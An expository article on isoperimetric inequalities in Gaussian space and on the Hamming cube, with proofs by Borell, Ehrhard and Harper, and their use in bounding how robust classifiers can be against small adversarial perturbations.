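# Isoperimetric inequalities in Gaussian and Hamming spaces and the limits they set on classifier robustness

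## What is an isoperimetric inequality, and why does it bear on classifiers?

An isoperimetric inequality is a lower bound on the size of a set's boundary, given the size of the set. In the oldest one, a closed plane curve of length L that encloses an area A satisfies L² ≥ 4πA, with equality only for the circle. For example, four metres of fence enclose 1 square metre when laid out as a square and about 1.27 square metres as a circle. Osserman (1978), in *The Isoperimetric Inequality*, surveys extensions of this result, including the theorem that in any number of dimensions the ball has the least surface area for its volume.

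Since 2018, machine learning researchers have used isoperimetric inequalities to study a weakness of classifiers, the programs that sort images and other inputs into categories. A classifier with a low error rate can still mislabel an input that differs only slightly from one it labels correctly. The inequalities help explain when such failures are unavoidable, and the link is easiest to see when they are stated in terms of neighbourhoods instead of boundaries.

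### From boundaries to neighbourhoods

The ε-neighbourhood of a set A, written A_ε, consists of all points within distance ε of some point of A. For a shape on paper, it is the shape plus a margin of width ε. With a margin of 0.1, a square of area 1 grows to about 1.43 and a disc of area 1 to about 1.39. For any margin, the disc grows least among shapes of the same area. The isoperimetric question therefore has a second form, which asks how small the ε-neighbourhood of a set of fixed size can be.

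The second form implies the first, and Osserman gives the short derivation. It starts from the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which concerns the set A + B of all sums of a point of A and a point of B. In d dimensions, with V for volume,

V(A + B)^(1/d) ≥ V(A)^(1/d) + V(B)^(1/d).

The neighbourhood D_ε of a region D is the sum of D and a ball of radius ε. If ω is the volume of the ball of radius 1, it follows that

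V(D_ε)^(1/d) ≥ V(D)^(1/d) + ω^(1/d) ε.

The two sides are equal when D is a ball, so no region of the same volume has a smaller neighbourhood. The statement about surfaces follows from raising both sides to the power d, subtracting V(D), dividing by ε and letting ε shrink to zero. The left side becomes the surface area of D, and the right side becomes d ω^(1/d) V(D)^((d−1)/d), which is the surface area of a ball with the same volume. For d = 2 this is the inequality for fences, L ≥ 2√(πA).

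Neighbourhoods are also easier to work with than surface area. Osserman points out that surface area has several definitions, which agree on smooth surfaces but can disagree on rough ones. A neighbourhood requires only a distance, so it can be defined even for a finite set of points, which has no surface.

The general setting is a space with a distance between its points and a probability measure μ, which gives each set the chance that a random point falls in it. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, call this a metric probability space. The isoperimetric problem is to find, among all sets A with a given measure μ(A), those with the smallest μ(A_ε). The boundary measure of A is the rate at which μ(A_ε) grows at ε = 0, defined as the lower limit of (μ(A_ε) − μ(A))/ε as ε shrinks to zero. With area in place of probability, the boundary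 measure of a disc is its circumference. If all distances are whole numbers, A_ε stays the same until ε reaches 1, so the natural substitute is the measure that A gains at ε = 1.

High dimension makes these inequalities powerful, and the sphere shows how. On a sphere with its uniform measure, the sets with the smallest neighbourhoods are the spherical caps, a theorem that Aubrun (2020), in *Concentration of measure in probability and high-dimensional statistical learning*, states in neighbourhood form. A hemisphere is a cap of measure one half. On an ordinary globe, the points within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of the northern hemisphere make up 55% of the surface. On the unit sphere in d dimensions, according to a bound in Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, the corresponding share is at least

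1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2).

For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this is more than 99.5%. The hemisphere grows the slowest of all sets of its size, so the same lower bound holds for every set that fills half of the sphere, even if the set is ragged or scattered.

Mathematicians call this behaviour concentration of measure. They measure it with the concentration function of the space, which gives, for each ε, the largest measure that can lie outside the ε-neighbourhood of a set of measure at least one half. For the sphere in 1,000 dimensions, this function is below 0.5% at ε = 0.1.

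### Gaussian space, the Hamming cube and their distances

Most of the theory concerns two spaces. The first is Gaussian space, which consists of all lists of d real numbers, with straight-line distance and the standard Gaussian measure. A random point has d independent coordinates, each following the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The density at a point z is (2π)^(−d/2) exp(−‖z‖²/2), which depends only on ‖z‖, the length of z, so the distribution looks the same in every direction. The slowest-growing sets in this space are half-spaces, meaning all points on one side of a hyperplane.

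The second space is the Hamming cube {0,1}^n, the set of all strings of n bits. The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions in which they differ. The uniform distribution gives each string probability 2^(−n). Hamming balls, which contain all strings within a given distance of a centre, have the same role as half-spaces in Gaussian space.

Digital images often need a third setting, the solid unit cube [0,1]^d, in which each coordinate is the brightness of a pixel. A change to an image can reasonably be measured in several ways, and the choice affects the results a good deal. The table gives the values of four recurring distances for a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, so that d = 784.

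| Distance | What it measures | Every pixel changes by 0.1 | One pixel goes from black to white | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | Number of coordinates that change | 784 | 1 | 784 |
| ℓ1 | Sum of the absolute changes | 78.4 | 1 | 784 |
| ℓ2 | Square root of the sum of squared changes (straight-line distance) | 2.8 | 1 | 28 |
| ℓ∞ | Largest change to any one coordinate | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

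Changing every pixel of an image slightly gives a small ℓ∞ distance but a large ℓ0 distance. Changing a single pixel gives an ℓ0 distance of 1, the smallest nonzero value, but can produce the largest possible ℓ∞ distance. On bit strings these differences mostly disappear, since ℓ0 and ℓ1 both equal the Hamming distance and ℓ2 is its square root.

### Classifiers, errors and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function f that assigns a label to every input. A second function c, the ground truth, gives the correct labels. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) assumes, as is usual in this literature, that each input has exactly one correct label, such as the one a person would give it. This is a simplification, since blurred or ambiguous pictures may not have a single correct label. The error region of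 f is the set E of inputs where f(x) ≠ c(x), and its measure μ(E) is the ordinary error rate.

An adversarial example for an input x is a point x′ in E, the set of points the classifier gets wrong, that lies within distance ε of x. (Some researchers instead compare the label of x′ with a label of x; for accurate classifiers and small changes, the definitions nearly agree.) Two groups demonstrated such examples in 2013. Shafahi and colleagues show a typical case, in which a network labels a photograph of an ox "traffic light" after a perturbation of its pixels. They also recount that researchers proposed many defences and others broke most of them quickly, including a whole group from a single 2018 conference. This record led several groups to ask whether the failures were due to the defences or to the task itself.

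An input x has an adversarial example within distance ε exactly when x lies in E_ε, the ε-neighbourhood of the error region. The probability that a random input has one is therefore μ(E_ε). This is the adversarial risk, and it equals the ordinary error rate when ε = 0. The classifier's robustness at distance ε is one minus the adversarial risk, as defined in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021).

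Suppose that in some space every set of measure 1% has an ε-neighbourhood that covers 99% of the space. If a classifier errs on 1% of inputs, its error region has measure 1%, so 99% of inputs lie within ε of a mistake. This holds regardless of how the classifier works, how many examples it learned from or where its errors lie.

On the sphere in 1,000 dimensions, a cap that holds 1% of the surface comes within about 8.5 degrees of 99% of all points, while two random points are typically about 90 degrees apart. If a classifier's errors cover 1% of the sphere, a cap is the arrangement most favourable to the classifier. If the same errors are scattered over the sphere, the typical input is at least as close to one of them, and usually closer.

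Gilmer and colleagues studied the sphere, Fawzi and colleagues Gaussian space, and Diochnos and colleagues the Hamming cube. Mahloujifar and colleagues then proved a general version that covers every concentrated space. Their theorem requires only an upper bound on the concentration function, not the exact shape of the slowest-growing sets, but this generality makes its constants worse.

The argument depends on the inputs coming from a concentrated space. Photographs do not fill the cube of possible pixel values evenly, and in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) observed that nobody knew whether the theorems applied to photographs. The recent evidence is mixed. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes occupy much smaller regions than most of the theorems assume, but that adversarial examples still became easier to construct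 as image resolution increased.

### What counts as a small change

A distance of 3 or of 300 means little until one knows how large the inputs are and how far apart they usually lie.

The natural scale for distances in Gaussian space is √d, the typical length of a random vector in d dimensions. The square of each coordinate averages 1, so the squared length averages d. The squared length has a standard deviation of √(2d), so the length itself has a standard deviation of roughly 0.7, whatever the dimension. With d = 10,000, almost every random vector has a length between 97 and 103. The density is highest at the origin, but almost no points fall near it because, as Vershynin (2025) explains in *High-Dimensional Probability*, there is almost no volume there. Random vectors therefore lie in a thin shell of radius about √d, and two independent ones are about √(2d) apart.

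We can judge the size of a change to a bit string by comparing it with the typical distance between two random strings. Two random n-bit strings differ in each position with probability one half, independently of the other positions, so they differ in about n/2 places, with a standard deviation of √n/2. For strings of 10,000 bits, that is about 5,000 places, with a standard deviation of 50. An attacker who can flip 300 bits therefore covers only 6% of the typical distance.

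Images can be treated as points in the unit cube, whose diameter, the longest straight-line distance between two points, is √d. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so its cube has a diameter of about 388. Shafahi and colleagues illustrate their results with perturbations of ℓ2 size 10, which is under 3% of that diameter. A perturbation of ℓ2 size ε has a mean square change of ε²/d per coordinate, so if ε stays fixed while the resolution rises, the average change per pixel shrinks.

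Comparing perturbations with typical distances also resolves an apparent conflict between papers. Mahloujifar and colleagues (2018) note that the perturbation an attacker needs can appear as a multiple of √n or of 1/√n, depending on whether typical distances in the n-dimensional space are scaled to about n or about 1. Either way, the ratio of perturbation to typical distance shrinks like 1/√n.

### Limits and certificates

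An upper bound on robustness is a limit that applies to every classifier at once. For example, a bound might establish that, on a given distribution, no classifier with an error rate of at least 1% can be robust at distance ε on more than a certain share of inputs. The largest share that any such classifier can reach is the intrinsic robustness of the problem. An upper bound does not show whether an existing classifier comes close to that share.

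A certificate is a guarantee about one classifier, usually at one input x. It consists of a radius r and a proof that the classifier assigns the same label to every point within distance r of x. This is much stronger evidence of robustness than a failed attack, because a better attack may succeed later, while no attack within the radius can defeat a correct certificate. The early certified methods were narrow. Shafahi and colleagues listed several in 2018, including one for two-layer networks, and judged that all of them addressed robustness on the training examples, which often failed to carry over to new inputs.

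A certificate and a limit can both hold for the same classifier, because a certificate usually guarantees that the label stays constant, not that it is correct. A program that labels every picture "cat" has a certificate of unlimited radius at every input, but it mislabels every dog, and in a concentrated space most cats lie close to some dog. Isoperimetric arguments produce both kinds of result. They derive limits from the growth of an error region of unknown shape, and certificates from the labels that a particular classifier gives to noisy copies of an input.

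## Which sets have the smallest neighbourhoods in Gaussian space?

Among sets of equal Gaussian measure, half-spaces have the smallest neighbourhoods at every distance and in every dimension. Sudakov and Tsirel'son proved this in *Extremal properties of semi-spaces for spherically symmetrical measures* (1974), and Borell proved it independently in *The Brunn-Minkowski Inequality in Gauss Space* (1975).

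To state their theorem, write γ for the standard Gaussian measure in d dimensions and φ(t) = (2π)^(−1/2) exp(−t²/2) for the density of a single coordinate. Φ(t) is the probability that one coordinate is at most t. Its inverse Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a threshold, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33. The half-space of all points whose first coordinate is at most a has measure Φ(a). Widening it by ε moves its boundary from a to a + ε, so its neighbourhood has measure Φ(a + ε). No other set of the same measure has a smaller neighbourhood:

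if γ(A) = Φ(a), then γ(A_ε) ≥ Φ(a + ε) for every ε > 0.

By symmetry, half-spaces of the same measure that face in other directions have equally small neighbourhoods. The survey *Discrepancy Theory* (2026) illustrates the inequality by representing each set A by the half-line that ends at a and has the same measure as A. Widening A by ε then moves the end of the half-line by at least ε, whatever the shape of A.

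Borell also bounded how much of a set remains after shrinking it. If γ(A) = Φ(a), the points of A that stay in A under every shift of length up to ε have measure at most Φ(a − ε). This bound follows from applying the main theorem to the complement of A. For example, if A has measure 0.99, the points of A more than 2.33 away from its complement have measure at most 1/2.

These bounds do not depend on the dimension d, and Borell's version also covers infinite-dimensional Gaussian measures, such as the distribution of the path of a particle in Brownian motion. Borell used the theorem to bound how much more likely the particle is to hit a target by a given time when the target is enlarged.

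### A set that holds 1% of the space

If a set A has γ(A) = 0.01, then a = −2.33. The theorem guarantees that its ε-neighbourhood has measure at least 0.5 when ε = 2.33, where a + ε = 0, and at least 0.99 when ε = 4.65, where a + ε = 2.33. A half-space reaches these measures at exactly these distances, and any other set of the same measure reaches them at the same or smaller distances.

The distances 2.33 and 4.65 do not depend on the dimension d, but the length of a typical random vector grows as √d. On a line, a typical point lies about 1 from the origin, so 4.65 is a very long way. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, and a typical random vector in that many dimensions has length √3072, or about 55.4. The two distances are about 4% and 8% of that length. For a 224 by 224 colour image, which has 150,528 coordinates, they are about 0.6% and 1.2% of the typical length.

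Making the set much smaller increases its distance from most of the space surprisingly little. A set of measure one in a million has a = −4.75, and its neighbourhood reaches measure 0.5 by ε = 4.75 and 0.99 by ε = 7.08. In 3,072 dimensions, 7.08 is only 13% of the typical length of a vector. The set is 10,000 times smaller than one of measure 0.01, but the distance to 99% of the space is only about 50% greater. For a half-space of small measure p, the distance at which the neighbourhood reaches measure 0.5 grows roughly like √(2 ln(1/p)) as p shrinks.

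### The boundary form

The theorem has an equivalent statement about the boundary measure γ⁺(A), the rate at which γ(A_ε) grows at ε = 0. Latała, in *On Some Inequalities for Gaussian Measures*, gives it as

γ⁺(A) ≥ φ(Φ⁻¹(γ(A))),

again with equality for half-spaces. The right side is 0.399 for a set of measure 0.5 and 0.027 for a set of measure 0.01. Small sets have a large boundary for their size: at measure 0.01 the minimum is 2.7 times the measure, and at one in a million it is 4.9 times.

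The boundary form follows from the neighbourhood form in the same way as for volumes. We subtract γ(A) = Φ(a) from both sides of γ(A_ε) ≥ Φ(a + ε), divide by ε and let ε shrink to zero. The left side becomes γ⁺(A), and the right side becomes φ(a), the derivative of Φ at a = Φ⁻¹(γ(A)).

The converse requires the boundary form at every width, not only at the start. Let h(ε) = Φ⁻¹(γ(A_ε)), the end of the half-line that represents A_ε. Widening A_ε by a further amount t gives A_(ε+t), so the boundary measure of A_ε is the rate at which γ(A_ε) is growing at that moment. By the boundary form, this rate is at least φ(h(ε)). The derivative of Φ⁻¹ at a probability p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so the chain rule turns the rate for γ(A_ε) into a rate for h:

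rate of growth of h at ε ≥ φ(h(ε)) · 1/φ(h(ε)) = 1.

Since h always grows at rate 1 or more, h(ε) ≥ h(0) + ε = a + ε. Applying Φ to both sides gives γ(A_ε) ≥ Φ(a + ε). For an irregular set, γ(A_ε) may jump at some widths, but only upwards, so the lower bound still holds. The argument depends little on the Gaussian itself, and *Isoperimetric problem for exponential measure on the plane with l_1-metric* (2016) uses it for a different measure and a different distance.

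### Half-spaces, balls and slabs

A ball has the smallest neighbourhood of any set of the same volume in ordinary space, but this does not carry over to Gaussian space. The table compares four sets of measure 0.01 in 3,072 dimensions. The slab consists of the points whose first coordinate lies within 0.0125 of zero. The pair of tails consists of the points whose first coordinate is below −2.58 or above 2.58. The ball is centred at the origin and has a radius of 53.8.

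| Set of measure 0.01 | Boundary measure | ε at which the neighbourhood reaches 0.5 | ε at which it reaches 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-space | 0.027 | 2.33 | 4.65 |
| Pair of tails | 0.029 | 1.90 | 2.56 |
| Centred ball | 0.038 | 1.64 | 3.29 |
| Centred slab | 0.798 | 0.66 | 2.56 |

A flat face at distance t from the origin adds φ(t) to the boundary measure, so faces farther from the origin add less. The half-space has one face, far from the origin. The slab has two, both almost at the origin, and its boundary measure is 30 times that of the half-space.

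A ball's neighbourhoods are larger balls, so the growth in their probability depends on how much the lengths of random vectors vary. These lengths have a standard deviation of about 0.7, compared with 1 for a single coordinate. Adding ε to the radius therefore crosses about 1.4 times as many standard deviations as moving a flat boundary by ε. Going from 1% to 99% probability takes a distance of 3.29 for the ball and √2 times that, or 4.65, for a flat boundary.

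Half-spaces, the sets where a single coordinate lies below a threshold, have the smallest neighbourhoods among sets of the same Gaussian measure. The Poincaré inequality, a classical result used in *Robust dimension free isoperimetry in Gaussian space* (Mossel and Neeman, 2012), helps explain why. It states that the variance of a smooth function of a standard Gaussian vector is at most the average of its squared gradient. The ε-neighbourhood of a set A contains the points whose distance to A is at most ε, and this distance changes by at most 1 when a point moves by 1. The distance therefore has a standard deviation of at most 1, the value a single coordinate attains. This argument is not a proof, because a bound on the variance does not determine how the neighbourhood grows at each distance.

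For sets of measure one half, the ball still has a smaller boundary measure than the slab, but the differences are smaller. The half-space has boundary measure 0.399, the centred ball in high dimension about 0.564, and the centred slab 0.636.

### The proof through the sphere

Borell derived the theorem from the corresponding one on the sphere, where caps have the smallest neighbourhoods. Mathematicians usually call the spherical result Lévy's inequality, as in *Isoperimetric profile of radial probability measures on Euclidean spaces* (2012). An observation that Borell credits to Poincaré links the two spaces. If a point is chosen uniformly at random on a sphere of radius √m in m dimensions, the distribution of its first d coordinates approaches the standard Gaussian as m grows with d fixed.

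When m is large, a standard Gaussian vector in m dimensions has length close to √m with high probability, so rescaling it to length exactly √m hardly changes its first d coordinates. The rescaled vector is uniformly distributed on the sphere of radius √m. The first d coordinates of a uniform point on that sphere are therefore approximately Gaussian.

Let A be a set in d dimensions with γ(A) = Φ(a), and let b be any number slightly below a. On the large sphere, the lift of A is the set of points whose first d coordinates form a point of A, and the cap is the set of points whose first coordinate is at most b. By Poincaré's observation, their measures tend to Φ(a) and Φ(b) as m grows, so the lift has larger measure than the cap when m is large enough.

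By Lévy's inequality, the ε-neighbourhood of the lift is at least as large as the ε-neighbourhood of the cap, with distances measured along the sphere. Two further facts carry this back to Gaussian space:

- Dropping coordinates never increases a distance. If a point of the sphere lies within ε of the lift, its first d coordinates lie within ε of A. The lift of A_ε therefore contains the whole neighbourhood of the lift of A.
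- The neighbourhood of a cap is a larger cap. On a sphere of radius √m, moving a distance ε along the surface from the edge of the cap changes the first coordinate from b to √m · sin(arcsin(b/√m) + ε/√m). As m grows the sphere flattens out, and this value tends to b + ε.

So the lift of A_ε has at least the measure of a cap that ends close to b + ε. Letting m tend to infinity gives γ(A_ε) ≥ Φ(b + ε). Since b can be as close to a as we like, γ(A_ε) ≥ Φ(a + ε).

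Borell's account of this step takes less than a page. *Une démonstration de l'inégalité de Borell* (Ehrhard, 1981) later gave a detailed version. The proof also shows why the result does not depend on d. For any d, the comparison is with a cap on a sphere of far higher dimension, and only the first coordinate defines that cap.

### Ehrhard's symmetrisation

A second proof works directly in Gaussian space. *Symétrisation dans l'espace de Gauss* (Ehrhard, 1983) introduced a way to rearrange a set so that it becomes more like a half-space. The rearrangement slices the set along all lines parallel to a chosen direction and replaces each slice with a half-line of the same one-dimensional Gaussian measure. All the half-lines point the same way.

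For example, a disc of measure one half in the plane has radius 1.18. The line through its centre meets it in an interval from −1.18 to 1.18, which has one-dimensional measure 0.76, so the half-line that replaces it runs from minus infinity to 0.71. The parallel line at distance 1 from the centre meets the disc in a shorter interval, of measure 0.47, and its half-line ends at −0.09. Lines that miss the disc also miss the new set, which is an unbounded region with one curved edge. For a slab, a single rearrangement perpendicular to its faces is enough to give a half-space.

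The measure of the set stays the same, because each slice keeps its measure. The boundary measure does not increase, and *Approximation and relaxation of perimeter in the Wiener space* (2011) also shows this for infinite-dimensional Gaussian measures. On each line, this holds because the density at the end of a half-line is lower than the total density at the two ends of an interval of equal measure. It is harder to check that shifting neighbouring slices against each other does not add boundary. Repeating the operation in other directions brings the set closer and closer to a half-space, so the half-space's boundary measure can be no larger than that of the original set.

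Ehrhard used the same tool to prove an inequality that plays the part of Brunn–Minkowski in Gaussian space. For sets A and B and a number λ between 0 and 1,

Φ⁻¹(γ(λA + (1 − λ)B)) ≥ λΦ⁻¹(γ(A)) + (1 − λ)Φ⁻¹(γ(B)).

Ehrhard proved the inequality for convex sets, which contain the straight segment between any two of their points. Latała extended it to pairs in which only one set is convex, and Borell removed the convexity condition in 2003.

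Latała shows that the isoperimetric theorem follows from Ehrhard's inequality when B is a very large ball. Write A_ε as the sum of λ(A/λ) and (1 − λ)B, where B has radius ε/(1 − λ), and let λ approach 1. The first term on the right side of the inequality then tends to Φ⁻¹(γ(A)). For a ball of very large radius R, Φ⁻¹(γ(B)) is close to R, so the second term tends to (1 − λ) · ε/(1 − λ) = ε. The right side therefore tends to Φ⁻¹(γ(A)) + ε, which gives the neighbourhood form of the theorem. Gaussian measures also satisfy the inequality with a logarithm in place of Φ⁻¹, but Latała notes that this version is too weak to imply the isoperimetric theorem.

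Several other proofs exist, including one by Bobkov that starts from an inequality on a space of two points.

### Sets that are almost optimal

Half-spaces are the only sets with the smallest possible boundary, apart from changes of measure zero. Mossel and Neeman recount that Ehrhard proved this for sufficiently regular sets about a decade after the original papers on the isoperimetric inequality, and that Carlen and Kerce proved it for all measurable sets some 15 years after that.

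A harder problem is whether a set with an almost minimal boundary must be almost a half-space. Let δ be the excess, γ⁺(A) − φ(Φ⁻¹(γ(A))), and let α be the measure of the region where A differs from the best-fitting half-space of equal measure. Cianchi, Fusco, Maggi and Pratelli proved that α is at most C√δ, where C depends on the measure of A and on the dimension d. The square-root dependence on δ is the best possible. However, Mossel and Neeman point out that the proof gives no usable value for C, and a later analysis found that the C obtained by this method grows at least exponentially with d.

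Mossel and Neeman proved a bound with a single constant C for all sets and all dimensions, but with a weaker dependence on δ: α ≤ C/√(ln(1/δ)). Even if C were 1, guaranteeing α ≤ 0.1 would require an excess δ below e^(−100). Eldan's *A two-sided estimate for the Gaussian noise stability deficit* (2013) came much closer, within a logarithmic factor of the square-root bound. It starts from the related fact that, among sets of equal measure, half-spaces are the least likely to separate two correlated Gaussian points.

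Barchiesi, Brancolini and Julin (2014), in *Sharp dimension free quantitative estimates for the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality*, obtained the square root and independence from the dimension together. They measure the difference from a half-space by the vector b(A), the integral of the position x over A with respect to γ. A half-space has its mass as far as possible to one side, so it has the longest such vector of any set of its measure, with length φ(a). In the notation used here, their theorem is

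φ(a) − |b(A)| ≤ 24π(1 + a²)δ, where γ(A) = Φ(a).

Barchiesi and colleagues add a small multiple of |b(A)|² to the boundary measure and study the sets that minimise the total. The boundary term is smallest when the mass is pushed to one side, while the added term is smallest when the mass is balanced around the origin. By studying small deformations of a minimiser, they show that it must consist of parallel strips, in any dimension. This reduces the problem to sets on a line, where half-lines minimise the total as long as the added term is small enough. The bound on b(A) then gives a bound on α, which is α ≤ 17.4√δ for sets of measure one half.

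This remains the standard sharp result. *Sublinear-query relative-error testing of halfspaces* (2026) uses it in algorithms that check whether an unknown set is a half-space. *Sharp Gaussian Isoperimetry along a Ricci Flow* (2026) extends the qualitative statement to certain curved spaces that change shape over time, but its proof gives no rate.

For a set of measure one half, the result guarantees α ≤ 0.1 only if the boundary measure is within about 0.01% of the minimum. Barchiesi and colleagues say their constant is not the best possible, so the true requirement may be weaker.

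A small set can have nearly the minimum boundary measure without being close to a half-space, and no better constant can remove this difficulty. The boundary measure of the pair of tails in the table is only 8.5% larger than the half-space's, although half of the pair's mass lies on the side opposite the half-space. For a pair with a total measure of one in a million, the excess is below 3%. Barchiesi and colleagues use such pairs to show that the factor 1 + a² in their theorem is necessary.

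The two shapes differ more clearly when they grow over a longer distance. On the Φ⁻¹ scale, where a half-space advances at rate 1, the pair of tails starts at a rate of 1.085 but averages 1.22 by the time its neighbourhood fills half of the space, and 1.82 by the time it fills 99%. Conversely, if a set's neighbourhoods advance at an average rate close to 1 up to width ε, the rate must be close to 1 at some width up to ε, because it is never below 1. The neighbourhood at that width has an almost minimal boundary, so the stability theorem applies to it.

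## Which sets have the smallest neighbourhoods on the Hamming cube?

On the Hamming cube, Hamming balls have the smallest neighbourhoods among sets of their size. Harper (1966) proved this in *Optimal numberings and isoperimetric problems on graphs*, which also covers sizes between those of two consecutive balls. The best set is then the smaller ball plus some strings from the next layer, and the choice of strings affects the size of the neighbourhood.

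Harper's rule for choosing them is the simplicial order, a list of all 2^n strings. Strings with fewer ones come earlier. If two strings have equally many ones, the earlier is the one with a 1 at the first position where they differ. For n = 3 the list is

000, 100, 010, 001, 110, 101, 011, 111.

The first m strings of the list form an initial segment. Harper's theorem states that if A is any set of m strings and C is the initial segment of m strings, then A_1 has at least as many strings as C_1.

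The Hamming ball of radius k around the all-zero string is an initial segment, since it contains exactly the strings with at most k ones. Its neighbourhood at distance 1 is the ball of radius k + 1. So any set at least as large as a ball of radius k has a neighbourhood at least as large as a ball of radius k + 1.

### Counting points and counting edges

The smallest interesting case is a set of four strings in the cube with n = 3. The ball of radius 1 around 000 contains 000, 100, 010 and 001. Its neighbourhood has 7 strings, because only 111 is more than one step from the ball. The four strings that end in 0 form a face of the cube. Flipping the last bit of each gives the other four strings, so the face's neighbourhood is the whole cube.

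The ranking reverses if we count edges instead of points. An edge joins two strings that differ in one bit, and the edge boundary of a set consists of the edges with exactly one end in the set. *Isoperimetric inequalities*, a set of lecture notes on combinatorics, compares the same two sets. The ball has an edge boundary of 6, because each of its three outer strings has two neighbours outside the ball. The face has an edge boundary of 4.

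The gap widens as n grows. The table compares a ball and a face that each hold half of the cube.

| Set holding half of the cube | Share of all strings gained at distance 1 | Share of all edges in the edge boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Ball, n = 3 | 37.5% | 50% |
| Face, n = 3 | 50% | 33% |
| Ball, n = 101 | 7.9% | 8.0% |
| Face, n = 101 | 50% | 1.0% |

The share of edges that cross the set's boundary is the probability that flipping one random bit of a random string moves it into or out of the set. The points gained are the strings outside the set that can be moved into it by flipping one bit. An attacker who chooses the bit needs only one flip that works, so the limits on robustness depend on the number of these points.

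According to *An approximate isoperimetric inequality for r-sets* (Christofides, Ellis and Keevash, 2013), Harper, Lindsey, Bernstein and Hart all proved that initial segments of the binary order, which sorts strings by the numbers they represent, have the smallest edge boundaries of any sets of their size. An initial segment of size 2^k is a subcube, in which n − k bits are fixed and the rest are free.

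One family of boundary measures connects the two problems. For a string x in A, let h(x) be the number of its neighbours outside A, and let h(x) = 0 for x outside A. *Sharp isoperimetric inequalities on the Hamming cube near the critical exponent* (2024) studies the average of h(x)^β over the cube. This average is proportional to the number of boundary edges when β = 1, and to the number of points of A with a neighbour outside when β = 0. Talagrand proved a lower bound for β = 1/2 that does not depend on n. No such bound can hold for smaller β, because for a ball of measure one half the average tends to zero as n grows. The best possible bound at β = 1/2 was still unknown in 2024.

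### The proof by compression

The lecture notes prove Harper's theorem by induction on n, using an operation called compression. To compress a set A at position i, we split it into the strings whose i-th bit is 0 and those whose i-th bit is 1. Deleting that bit gives two sets, A⁻ and A⁺, in the cube of n − 1 bits. We replace each with the initial segment of the same size and then restore the deleted bit.

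To see why this never enlarges the neighbourhood, write N(X) for the neighbourhood of X at distance 1 in the smaller cube. A string with a 0 at position i belongs to A_1 if, without that bit, it lies in N(A⁻) or in A⁺. The same holds for strings with a 1, with the two parts exchanged, so

|A_1| = |N(A⁻) ∪ A⁺| + |N(A⁺) ∪ A⁻|.

Let B be the compressed set. By the induction hypothesis, Harper's theorem holds for n − 1 bits, so N(B⁻) is no larger than N(A⁻). Moreover, the neighbourhood of an initial segment is again an initial segment. Of any two initial segments, one contains the other, so their union is simply the larger one:

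|N(B⁻) ∪ B⁺| = max(|N(B⁻)|, |B⁺|) ≤ max(|N(A⁻)|, |A⁺|) ≤ |N(A⁻) ∪ A⁺|.

The other term obeys the same inequality, so |B_1| ≤ |A_1|.

Each compression that changes the set moves strings to earlier places in the simplicial order, so the process must stop at a set that no compression changes. For each n, all such sets but one are initial segments.

Suppose the final set omits a string x but contains a later string y. If x and y agreed at some position, they would fall on the same side of the split at that position. The set's part on that side is an initial segment, so it would contain x as well. Hence x and y differ at every position, so they are complements. No third string lies between them in the order, because it would have to be the complement of x if the set contained it and the complement of y if not, and those complements are y and x themselves. So y comes directly after x. Taking complements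 reverses the simplicial order, so this can happen only in the middle of the list. The exceptional set is therefore the first half of the list with its last string replaced by that string's complement.

For n = 3, the exceptional set is the face from the example, with 110 in place of 001, and its neighbourhood has 8 strings, compared with 7 for the ball's. For n = 4, the exception has 0110 in place of 1001, and its neighbourhood has 15 strings, compared with 14 for the initial segment's. A direct count shows that, in general, the exception's neighbourhood has k more strings than the initial segment's if n = 2k + 1, and k − 1 more if n = 2k. The initial segment's neighbourhood is therefore never larger, which completes the proof.

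Christofides and colleagues point out that compression works only because the optimal sets are nested, each one containing all the smaller ones. Related problems without this property, such as their own problem about sets of r elements, require other methods. They also give a shorter induction for the cube that avoids compression. It again splits A according to one bit. Flipping that bit in every string of the larger part gives equally many neighbours in the other half of the cube, so the neighbourhood of A is at least twice the size of the larger part. If the parts differ enough in size, this bound suffices, and otherwise the induction hypothesis applies to both parts. The induction shows that a set of measure μ gains at least √2 μ(1 − μ)/√n at distance 1. For μ = 1/2 this is about 0.35/√n, while the true minimum for large n is about 0.80/√n. The bound gets relatively worse for small sets.

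### Neighbourhoods of larger radius

Harper's theorem concerns a single step, but it extends to any radius r, as Räty (2018) explains in *Uniqueness in Harper's vertex-isoperimetric theorem*. Let C be the initial segment with as many strings as A. The theorem gives |A_1| ≥ |C_1|. Since C_1 is also an initial segment, applying the theorem to A_1 gives |A_2| ≥ |C_2|. After r applications, |A_r| ≥ |C_r|. In particular, if A has at least as many strings as a ball of radius k, then A_r has at least as many as a ball of radius k + r.

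The sizes of balls therefore give a lower bound on the growth of any set. The measure of a ball of radius k is the probability that n fair coin tosses give at most k heads. The number of heads has mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2.

For every n, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of at most n/2 − s heads by exp(−2s²/n), and it gives the same bound for at least n/2 + s heads. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, combine it with Harper's theorem as follows. Suppose A has measure μ ≤ 1/2 and we want a neighbourhood of measure μ′ ≥ 1/2.

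1. Choose s = √(n ln(1/μ)/2), so that exp(−2s²/n) = μ. A ball of radius n/2 − s then has measure at most μ, so A is at least as large as that ball.
2. After s steps, the neighbourhood of A is at least as large as a ball of radius n/2, which has measure at least 1/2.
3. After a further √(n ln(1/(1 − μ′))/2) steps, at most a share 1 − μ′ of the cube remains outside.

Apart from rounding to whole numbers, the required radius is thus at most

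√(n ln(1/μ)/2) + √(n ln(1/(1 − μ′))/2).

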